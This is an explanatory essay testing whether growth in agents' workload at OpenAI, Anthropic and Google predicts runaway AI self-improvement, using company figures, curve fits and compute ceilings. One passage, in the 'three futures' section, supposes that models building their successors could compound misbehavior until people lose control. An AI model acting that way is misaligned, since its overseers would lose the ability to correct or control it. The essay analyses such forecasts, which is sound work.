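# Can growth in the work done by AI agents predict the pace of AI self-improvement?

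## What does the forecast claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. The idea is about sixty years old and was speculative for most of that time. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, published figures on how much of their research and engineering AI does, and those figures are rising steeply. Some forecasters extrapolate these trends to a point where AI systems take over building AI, leading to runaway progress. Others expect progress to speed up but remain familiar in kind, and a few doubt it will speed up at all.

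### Agents, and the work of building a model

An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps, running code and using tools, to finish a task. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a message and waits, an agent tries something, looks at the result and tries again, sometimes for hours. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe a typical case in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). A routine software upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude, the company's model, a little text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two or three days normally expected.

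The relevant models are frontier models, the most capable of their time. Favaro and Clark divide the work of building one into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Much of this work is tedious. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025) describes researchers adjusting training settings, running thousands of tests and comparing one model's outputs with another's.

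Agents help more with some parts of this work than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's agents into six phases of research work (decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate), using a scheme from the research institute Epoch AI. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction, and people still choose the direction. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field for the policy institute RAND, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successor.

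Experiments also need computing power ("compute"), and running more agents does not produce more chips. OpenAI lists compute as a limit on progress that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

### Exponential growth and how to read it

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period of equal length. The doubling time is how long it takes to double. With a doubling time D, a quantity that starts at N reaches N × 2^(t/D) after a time t. For example, a quantity that doubles every six months is 4 times as large after one year and 1,024 times as large after five.

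On an ordinary chart, steady exponential growth looks almost flat and then shoots upward, which makes the latest months look special even when the growth rate has not changed. On a logarithmic chart, equal distances up the vertical axis stand for equal multiplications (1, 10, 100, 1,000), so steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the growth rate is rising, the line bends upward.

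The bend can be hard to see. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) charts the combined revenue of frontier AI companies other than Google this way, and the line looks nearly straight. But revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, which cut the doubling time from about seven months to four. Todd's explanation is that Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- or fourfold for OpenAI, and had become a larger part of the total. An upward bend therefore doesn't have to come from self-reinforcing growth.

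### Speeding up and running away

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965, and Salvaggio (2026) quotes it in full in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

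Good's "unquestionably" rests on an unstated premise, which the philosopher David Chalmers identified in 2010 and named the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, Good's machine could still build a better machine, which could build a better one still, but each improvement could be smaller than the last. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) reprints Chalmers's definition among about thirty others and notes that most terms in this literature have been used only by the person who coined them. People who argue about self-improvement often have different events in mind.

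Here, an intelligence explosion is self-improvement in which each gain comes faster than the one before, and self-improvement is "full" when no human is needed. Full self-improvement could happen without an explosion. The futurist Ramez Naam allows for this in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), which sets out a scale of five types of self-improvement. The first four range from AI that makes human researchers more productive to AI that improves itself with growing autonomy, all with diminishing returns. Only the fifth is a runaway loop, and Naam doubts that autonomy alone would lead to it.

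Two forecasts follow from this, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

The weak forecast is that AI progress will speed up because AI is doing part of the work. Clark (2026), in his newsletter *Import AI 460*, calls this the "prosaic" version of self-improvement, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI companies. He thinks it has started at Anthropic, though he calls his evidence suggestive, not conclusive. Five months later, the evaluation group METR estimated that the pace of improvement there was about twice that of a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa was doubtful after reading Anthropic's case, telling Scientific American, "Maybe things will speed up; maybe it won't."

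The strong forecast is that AI progress will keep accelerating. As 80,000 Hours describes it, a company hands much of its coding and experimenting to its AI, so the next, more powerful model arrives sooner. That model takes over more of the work, and the one after it arrives sooner still. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) calls the result a runaway feedback loop. Estimates of its size vary widely. Transformer reports that AI researchers interviewed put the speedup at 2 to 20 times, while Tom Davidson considers a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year possible.

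Clark's other definition, the "maximalist" one, falls somewhere between the two forecasts. It requires an AI system that can autonomously design its own successor, which would amount to full self-improvement. Clark gives this a 60% chance by the end of 2028, but that estimate does not cover whether each generation would then arrive faster than the last.

### The argument in five steps

Forecasters seldom write out every step from agents' workload to runaway progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), writes that "a naive extrapolation" puts full self-improvement perhaps less than a year away, then lists ways this could be wrong: the companies stop, the estimates are off, bottlenecks appear, or the results matter less than expected. Extrapolating from the work that agents do requires five steps.

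1. The work done by agents has grown exponentially.
2. It will go on growing at that rate.
3. More agent work yields correspondingly more research.
4. More research yields faster gains in capability.
5. Those gains feed back into still more agent work, without fading from one round to the next.

Any one of these can fail while the other four hold.

The first is the easiest to support, since the companies count the work themselves. For instance, OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the median user in the company's research department produced 56 times as much model output in June 2026 as in November 2025, a doubling about every five weeks. But the counts don't measure how useful the work is. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, whatever the result, and a useless line of code counts as much as a useful one.

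Step two can fail even if every count is accurate. The same OpenAI staff were switching from chatbots to agents as their main way of using AI, and each person can make that switch only once. Growth from people adopting a tool slows when nearly everyone has it. After that, growth has to come from more agents per person or longer runs, and both require more compute.

Step three goes from the amount of agent work to its results. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that running more agents in parallel mostly adds speed. Many problems get solved sooner, but the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. If he is right, agent work could keep doubling at the same rate for years while the supply of new ideas barely grew. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own figures, saying that overall progress probably won't keep pace with them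 because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

The problem at step four is diminishing returns to research itself. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), the policy writer Dean Ball sets out both sides. The bearish side points to scaling laws, the measured relationship between the resources that go into a model and its performance. By his summary, going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about ten times the compute, and reaching 99.9% takes ten times as much again. The bullish side answers that easy improvements are still plentiful, and cites the estimate of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that each leading company makes its training about four times as efficient every year with people doing the research. Both can be true, since efficiency gains can offset the growing compute needed for reliability for as long as those gains last.

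The fifth step determines whether the process becomes explosive or only faster. Each better model has to speed up the making of the next by at least as much as its predecessor did, even as the remaining problems get harder. Naam estimates that the loop, as measured in 2026, would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Others who have done the calculation disagree, and the answer depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

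The weak forecast requires only that growth at each step of this chain produce some growth at the next. If agent work rises a hundredfold and research output only doubles, step three has failed badly as a proportional claim, but progress may still speed up. The strong forecast requires nearly all of the growth to carry through every step indefinitely, so evidence that settles the weak forecast can leave the strong one unresolved.

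An explosion could still happen if a link in the forecast fails. Eth and Davidson suppose that AI systems able to do all the research work have arrived, by whatever route and on whatever date, and ask what happens next. Their argument does not start from growth in agents' workload. If the curves flatten next year, a forecast that used them to date the explosion is wrong, and there would be no way to date a possible explosion.

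### Three futures

Favaro and Clark define recursive self-improvement as the point where an AI system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. They write that "we are not there yet" and that it "is not inevitable", but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. They then describe three possible futures.

In the first scenario, the trend stalls because the exponential curves turn out to be S-curves, which look exponential early on and then level off. More data and compute may not supply the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case the field would have to wait for a new idea on the scale of the Transformer, the design underlying all current frontier models. Chip production or the electricity grid could also limit progress, as could a sudden shock to the supply of chips or electricity. The world would still change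 a good deal, they think, because most firms have hardly begun to use existing models.

They include this future "for completeness" and consider it unlikely. Their main reason is that every capability they can measure has so far followed the same curve, including loosely defined ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, and they have not yet seen the curve bend. This is weak evidence, because an S-curve also shows no bend until it is well on its way to the ceiling. Their second reason bears more directly on the work that people still do. They argue that AI seldom advances by sudden insight. Big ideas arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is the kind of work Claude does well. Even if Claude never acquired good research judgment, it would let each person direct far more work than before. This is a decent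 argument for the weak forecast but gives less support to the strong one, since by their own account AI progress still needs the occasional big idea.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in being believed. Salvaggio points out that the company was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. The computer scientist Mark Riedl, quoted in Scientific American, attributed the essay to a "hype train".

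Favaro and Clark think the second future is the most likely. In it, efficiency gains compound and AI does most of the development work, while humans still set directions and judge results. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The parts of the process that don't speed up limit the pace of the whole, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. This has already happened at Anthropic, where agents wrote so much more code that human review of it became the new bottleneck. Of the five steps, the first four hold to some degree, and the fifth fails wherever a person has to decide something.

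In the third future, AI systems build their successors without human help, and people move to oversight and verification. Favaro and Clark say they are least certain here about whether such systems would share human aims. Models might be capable and well-intentioned enough to solve that problem themselves, or today's rare misbehavior might compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. Hospitals, elections and factories would still run at their own speeds. Learning what a drug does over decades, for example, would still take decades, however intelligent the systems were.

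Even this third future falls short of the strong forecast. Once AI research no longer needs people, Favaro and Clark expect its pace to depend on compute or on how fast AI finds ways to use compute more efficiently. If chips are the limit, a fully automated laboratory advances about as fast as its chip supply allows. For progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, AI's ability to find efficiency gains must improve faster than those gains get harder to find.

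## How much work do agents do inside AI companies?

Nearly all the figures on agents' work come from the companies that run the agents. OpenAI has published the most, in two reports on its research staff from September and November 2026. Anthropic and Google have published less. One company counts hours and dollars, another counts lines of code, and a third reports the share of code changes that an agent made alone, so nobody can combine the figures into a single curve.

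### Running time and spending at OpenAI

OpenAI's main measure is how long its agents run, counted in agent-workdays of eight hours. Agents can run side by side, and one agent can start others, called subagents, to do parts of its job, so the measure adds up the hours of all of them. For example, if a researcher starts an agent at 9 a.m., it immediately starts three subagents, and all four run until 11 a.m., the researcher has used a full agent-workday in two hours.

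OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had worked less total time than humans. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) converts the August ratio into 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day, about as much as one agent running around the clock. The ratio compares time spent and does not measure results.

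The ratio also covers a whole organization, and use within it is very uneven. OpenAI calls everyone in its research organization a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of inference (the running of a finished model) per day, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Averaged over the whole organization, the top tenth's use alone comes to at least $700 per person, more than the median researcher's total. The organization's total is therefore a poor guide to what a typical researcher does with agents.

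These are API prices, what an outside customer would pay for the same use, and OpenAI's own costs may be quite different. The dollar figures also rise if researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if the agents do no more work.

Use kept rising in the autumn. The median researcher's daily use was $1,500 in September, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and $2,400 in October, according to OpenAI. The October figure is about four times the August figure. At the 90th percentile, daily use roughly doubled in one month, from $11,000 to $23,000.

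Agents' running time also grew. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) gives an October figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. The September report used human workdays instead, so comparing the two figures requires a conversion. If people work five days out of seven, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per human workday, up from 3.1 two months earlier. The same conversion puts May at about 0.7, which fits OpenAI's statement that until June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked. The increase from 3.1 to 8 is approximate because OpenAI changed some of its methods between the two reports.

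Much of this growth comes from running agents in parallel. About two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times in October. More than a tenth ran at least 16, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In June, running agents for a combined total of more than 60 hours a day put a person in the top 1% of OpenAI's active users. By October, its researchers averaged about 46 hours a day.

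Model output has risen faster than hours. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours* gives a 124-fold rise in model output per typical research employee between December and the September report. If that period was about eight months, output doubled roughly every five weeks, the same pace as in OpenAI's June figures.

OpenAI says its metrics cover most but not all agent use, because the tools change so quickly. It also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The company's computing power grew a great deal over the same period, so it cannot attribute the whole increase to agents.

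OpenAI has also seen signs of change outside its usage logs. Several teams held office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal channel for technical support also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people.

### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

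OpenAI also estimates how often its agents do what researchers ask. An AI classifier judges the outcome of each task and estimates how long a human would need, and OpenAI groups the tasks by that estimate. The success rates in the September report exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The time estimates have some error, since nobody timed people doing the same tasks.

For tasks of two to four human hours, the share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI attaches an important qualification, that success depends heavily on the kind of work. These are some of the rates from its November report, including two that iXBT relays:

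| Kind of work | Agents succeed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running models for users) | 25% |

TechRadar reports that from August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

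The top two rows of the table, monitoring and technical questions, match the uses that grew most notably at OpenAI between January and August. Some of the growth in volume therefore came from work that agents already did well. If researchers delegate more monitoring and fewer serving-code jobs, the average success rate rises even if the models don't improve. The average can also fall as models improve, because people may delegate harder tasks to them. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement in success rates, but does not say how much.

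A success can also involve a good deal of human help. In the six months before the September report, a person corrected, redirected or took over from the agent at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. November's headline rates exclude these cases, which makes them a stricter measure than whether the task got done, and a more useful one for a forecast in which people are no longer involved in the work.

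Even unaided success is a limited measure, because somebody still had to choose the task. Only a minimal share of agents' output goes to high-level planning, but that share is a crude guide to who chooses tasks, since a decision to drop a project might take one sentence while the code for a failed experiment might run to thousands of lines. Agents could be making more of the decisions than their planning output suggests.

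The November report has better evidence on this point, because OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models came from. Infobae reports that the pretraining researchers, who handle a model's first and largest stage of training, credited people with every idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training (the later stage that shapes a model's behavior) and in safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas for both models.

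These are a few people's recollections about two models, so they can't establish a trend. In these accounts, the agents mostly carried out ideas, though this changed somewhat in one team.

### Code at Anthropic

Anthropic measures its agents' work by the code they write. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Code, its coding agent.

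In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 through 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code itself and engineers no longer had to copy its suggestions into a text editor. It rose faster in 2026 as models worked on their own for longer.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Staff polled in March estimated their own gain at about fourfold. The company does not reward people for lines of code, which removes one reason to inflate the count, but an agent can write 300 lines where a careful engineer would have written 100.

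Together, the two figures give a rough idea of how much code people still write. Suppose an engineer merged 1 unit of code in 2024, nearly all of it written by hand, and now merges 8. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of those 8 units, people would still be writing 1.6 units, more than before. Claude's share would have to pass 87.5% before people were writing less code than in 2024, and "more than 80%" could be above or below that. The calculation is rough because it mixes a typical engineer with a company-wide share, but a large AI share does not by itself mean that people have stopped coding. Some have, including one Anthropic employee who had written no code for about five months.

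Some of Claude's code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years.

Anthropic reports higher success rates than OpenAI, using its own measure. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges the sessions, and a session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. This 76% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 35%, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI by how long they would take a person, and an open-ended task may be short. The two companies also use different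 judges, and their researchers have different habits in handing over work. Anthropic notes that changes in workload can temporarily shift its rates.

Anthropic has also published both the hours agents worked and the result for one research project, whereas OpenAI's totals don't link hours to results. The agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from the weak supervisor's own performance to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. That is 100 eight-hour days of agent work, compared with perhaps ten days of human work. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale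 models.

Outsiders know less about the rest of Anthropic's research. Naam complains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, and that it made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a report on Anthropic's internal progress.

### Google's figures

Google has published the longest series on AI-written code. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the share of new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024. Pichai also said a complex code migration finished six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. Semafor cautions that outsiders can hardly check such comparisons.

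Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released in October with Google's flagship model, gives a more detailed account. It reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but finds that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

iXBT gives the numbers behind these findings in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code. But agents did the whole job on only 11.9% of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, up from 7.5% in April. People had to edit the other 88% or so, and a person checks every change before release. The report also draws on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists, a small group, and all of them insiders.

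Google's data includes two figures for AI's part in writing code. The 75% figure counts all the code AI produced, while the 11.9% figure, from September, counts only changes that needed no human work. The smaller figure is more useful for forecasting when AI development will run without people. It rose by 4.4 percentage points in five months.

Argon solved only about half the tasks in an internal DeepMind test. Google also charted its agents' success rate by task length, as OpenAI had done, but only for a single period. Naam reads that chart as showing that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes.

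### Volume has outgrown unaided success

At OpenAI, agents' running time per researcher grew 11-fold between May and October. From March to October, the agents' unaided success rate rose by 23 percentage points on two-to-four-hour tasks and by 22 points on four-to-eight-hour tasks. At Anthropic, code per engineer grew eightfold in about two years. The largest gain in success rate that Anthropic published was 50 points.

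Comparing the multiple by which hours grew with the percentage-point gain in success rates is a little misleading. Hours have no upper limit, but a success rate can't exceed 100%, so one that starts at 23% can't grow even fivefold. Odds have no upper limit, so they allow a fairer comparison. In March, OpenAI's agents finished about three of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided for every ten they didn't. By October, they finished between eight and nine for every ten they didn't. The odds of success on these tasks nearly tripled, and the odds on the longer tasks rose about 3.6-fold. These are fast improvements for seven months, but much slower than the growth in hours.

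The two kinds of growth also multiply each other, but the number of tasks that fail or need a person's help can still rise. Suppose a research group gave its agents 100 tasks in March, and they finished 23 alone. The other 77 failed or needed help. Suppose that by October the group was assigning ten times as many tasks and the share finished alone had doubled, as it did at OpenAI. The agents would then finish 460 tasks alone, 20 times as many as in March, but 540 would still fail or need help, seven times as many as before. The tenfold growth in tasks is only an assumption, since agents can also work more hours by spending longer on each task. Still, with 46% of tasks finished alone, the number that fail or need help would rise if the total grew by more than about 40%.

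## How far ahead can a curve through these figures be carried?

A forecast of agents' running time needs only two figures and a formula. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 times as many. Suppose the ratio was exactly 1.0 on June 1 and 3.1 on August 15, 75 days later. If it grew exponentially in between, the doubling time D follows from natural logarithms (ln):

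D = 75 × ln 2 ÷ ln 3.1 ≈ 46 days

If the ratio kept doubling every 46 days, it would grow about 246-fold in the year to mid-August 2027, from 3.1 to about 760 agent-workdays for every human workday. If people work five days a week, each researcher would then have an average of about 180 agents running day and night, all week, compared with about two in October 2026.

The forecast depends heavily on the dates, and OpenAI did not publish the day the ratio passed 1.0. If that happened on June 15 instead of June 1, the doubling time falls to 37 days and the forecast for August 2027 rises to about 2,700.

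### The same two points with a ceiling

The calculation above assumes that nothing ever slows the growth. A logistic curve, the standard S-curve, has a ceiling:

R(t) = K ÷ (1 + A × e^(−kt))

Here R is the ratio after t days, K is the ceiling, k is the growth rate and A sets the starting height. The ratio was 1.0 on June 1, when t = 0, so A must equal K − 1. The ratio of 3.1 on day 75 then fixes the growth rate:

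e^(−75k) = (K ÷ 3.1 − 1) ÷ (K − 1)

With a ceiling of 20, the right-hand side is 5.45 ÷ 19, or 0.287, so k is about 0.0166 per day. By August 15, 2027 (day 440), the curve reaches 19.7, almost its ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, k is about 0.0154 and the ratio on day 440 is about 90. A curve with a ceiling of only 4 also passes exactly through both points.

| Curve | July 8, 2026 | August 15, 2026 | August 15, 2027 |
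|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.76 | 3.1 | 760 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100 | 1.77 | 3.1 | 90 |
| Logistic, ceiling 20 | 1.79 | 3.1 | 20 |
| Logistic, ceiling 4 | 2.07 | 3.1 | 4 |

Two data points can't determine three unknowns (K, A and k), so a curve with any ceiling above 3.1 can fit them perfectly. More data from the same summer would do little to distinguish a high ceiling from no ceiling. On July 8, halfway through the period, the exponential and the curve with a ceiling of 100 differ by only 0.01. To tell them apart, OpenAI would have to measure its agents' hours to within a fraction of a percent, and its metrics don't cover all agent use.

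A logistic curve grows at a rate of k × (1 − R ÷ K), where R is the current ratio and K is the ceiling. The part in parentheses is the only difference from exponential growth. When the ratio is 3.1 and the ceiling is 100, it equals 0.97, so the ceiling slows growth by just 3%, and a slightly larger k hides most of that. At half the ceiling, growth has slowed by 50% and the bend is obvious. Early data can therefore rule out a ceiling close to the current value, but it contains almost no information about one that is ten or a hundred times higher.

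### Ceilings from money

The cost of agents gives an equally dramatic forecast. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of inference a day in October, 62% more than in September. Another twelve months of 62% growth gives

$2,400 × 1.62^12 ≈ $784,000 a day

or about $286 million a year for one researcher. Even the rounding matters here. The published figures for the two months, $1,500 and $2,400, imply growth of 60%, and twelve months at 60% gives $676,000.

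If a company had 1,000 such researchers, their agents would use about $286 billion a year at API prices. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the annualized revenue of the leading AI developers will reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold a year. After three more months of growth at 62% a month, the agents' annual bill would exceed that revenue. Prices may fall, but at this growth rate a tenfold fall would delay that point by only about five months.

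A budget limits growth well before the money runs out, because the chips that run agents for researchers could also train models or serve paying customers. A company has reason to stop adding agents when the next one is worth less than those other uses. Nobody outside OpenAI knows where that point is. One possible ceiling is the $23,000 a day that researchers at the 90th percentile used in October. If the median researcher's use eventually levels off there, a logistic curve through the September and October figures gives about $22,600 a day in October 2027, roughly a thirty-fifth of the exponential forecast. But use at the 90th percentile had doubled in a month, so this ceiling may be too low.

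### Ceilings from chips

The supply of chips sets a limit that more spending cannot quickly raise. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run using GPT-5, its main model at the time. The estimate was of how many people it would take to match the model's output on tasks it could already do.

The institute first estimated how many tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, OpenAI's models could produce each day. It estimated that OpenAI's hardware for running models was equivalent to 480,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, which was enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate calculation from the number of ChatGPT messages gave about 20 trillion. Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion.

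The harder step was deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the number to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It also noted that a cruder method, dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, gives about 100,000.

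These numbers can give a rough ceiling on the ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays. If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers, gave them all of that hardware, and got one agent-workday per day from each digital worker, the ceiling would be 7,000, with a range from 400 to 300,000. The assumption of one agent-workday per digital worker is loose, since a digital worker measures output and an agent-workday measures time. The exponential curve with a 46-day doubling time reaches 400 in July 2027, 7,000 in January 2028 and 300,000 in September 2028.

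The top of that range is 750 times the bottom, but the curve would reach them only 14 months apart, because a 750-fold increase takes fewer than ten doublings. If the hardware grew 4.6-fold a year from August 2026, the curve would reach the middle ceiling in July 2028 instead of January. So even though the ceiling is very uncertain, a 46-day doubling time cannot last much beyond two years. The ceiling doesn't rule out the forecast of 760 for August 2027, which would take about a tenth of the hardware in the middle estimate.

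Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 could run 4.6 times as many agents as those sold by mid-2025. Total computing power has grown more slowly, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. OpenAI's agent hours per researcher rose 11-fold in the five months to October, which would be roughly 300-fold over a year at the same pace. Agent hours can grow that much faster than computing power only while agents are taking hardware from other uses or each chip is running more agents than before.

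Other companies' chips can't easily add to the supply. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and Epoch AI found that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's capacity for both in 2025, measured by value. That leaves little to divert to AI chips. Li and Bye therefore used projected memory shipments to work out how many agents could run on all the chips produced from 2025 through 2027. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the result at 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With an efficient open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

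This supply would allow many more doublings at a single company, if that company could get the chips and had a use for the agents. Li and Bye warn that construction delays could hold back the hardware and that demand may not keep up with supply. Forecasters who expect much better software put the limit even higher. The *Compute Forecast* in AI 2027, a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company could run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using only 6% of its computing power. That figure assumes large efficiency gains will come first.

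### Five errors in reading the curves

When growth starts near zero, it comes mostly from adoption. Suppose one researcher in a laboratory of 100 people uses agents in January, and the number of users doubles every month until it reaches 64 in July. Agent use has grown 64-fold even if each person uses agents no more than the first user did, but the number of users can't double again because the laboratory has only 100 people. OpenAI's cost series also started low. The investor Tunguz puts the median researcher's use at $14 a day in late March, so the rise to $600 by mid-August was more than 40-fold. Much of that rise came from researchers going from hardly using agents to using them daily.

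AI's share of Google's new code rose from 50% in autumn 2025 to 75% in April 2026. Adding 25 points every six months would bring it to 100% in autumn 2026 and an impossible 125% the following spring. Extrapolating the odds, meaning the ratio of AI's code to the rest, keeps the share below 100%. The odds rose from 1:1 to 3:1 over the same period. If they kept tripling every six months, the share would rise more and more slowly, to 90% in autumn 2026 and about 96% in spring 2027.

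Agents' share of all hours worked levels off as it nears 100%, even if the ratio of agent to human workdays keeps growing. At 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, agents account for 3.1 ÷ 4.1, or 76%, of the hours. If the ratio rises to 20, their share becomes 95%, and at 760 it is 99.9%. From 3.1 to 760, the ratio grows about 245-fold and the share by 24 percentage points, although both describe the same hours. A forecaster can therefore make growth look explosive by charting the ratio, or nearly complete by charting the share.

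Starting dates chosen after seeing the data can produce almost any forecast. OpenAI's median cost did not rise smoothly. The software developer Willison (2026) describes the company's chart as nearly flat through February, rising to about $150 a day by June, staying there into July and then climbing steeply to about $600 in August. His best guess is that staff gained access in late July to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Finance.ua's *OpenAI розкрила, скільки її дослідники витрачають на ШІ-агентів для програмування* gives the July figure as $162. Here is what exponential curves through different parts of the series predict, taking each monthly figure as the value in the middle of the month:

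| Figures used for the fit | Doubling time | Forecast for October 2026 | Forecast for October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to July ($150 to $162) | 270 days | $205 a day | $520 a day |
| Late March to August ($14 to $600) | 26 days | $3,100 a day | $55 million a day |
| July to August ($162 to $600) | 16 days | $7,900 a day | $39 billion a day |
| September to October (62% growth) | 44 days | (used in the fit) | $784,000 a day |

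The actual October figure was $2,400. A curve started in June could have made agent use look stalled, and one started in July could have made it look explosive. The 62% growth rate also depends on the choice of starting date, but that choice is easier to defend because it is the most recent. The rate was lower than the one from July to August, so cost growth was already slowing.

Error bars often leave out doubt about the shape of the curve or the model behind the numbers. An exponential fitted to two points passes through both exactly, so the error is zero by a standard measure of fit, yet the four curves through the same points range from 4 to 760 a year later. Even an interval based on careful data can be too narrow. Li estimates that capacity grew 4.6-fold, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. That interval covers uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies shipped. But iXBT's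 *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that when Epoch AI checked the newest of the main Nvidia chips, the GB300, on a real model, it ran at about half the speed the institute's formula predicted.

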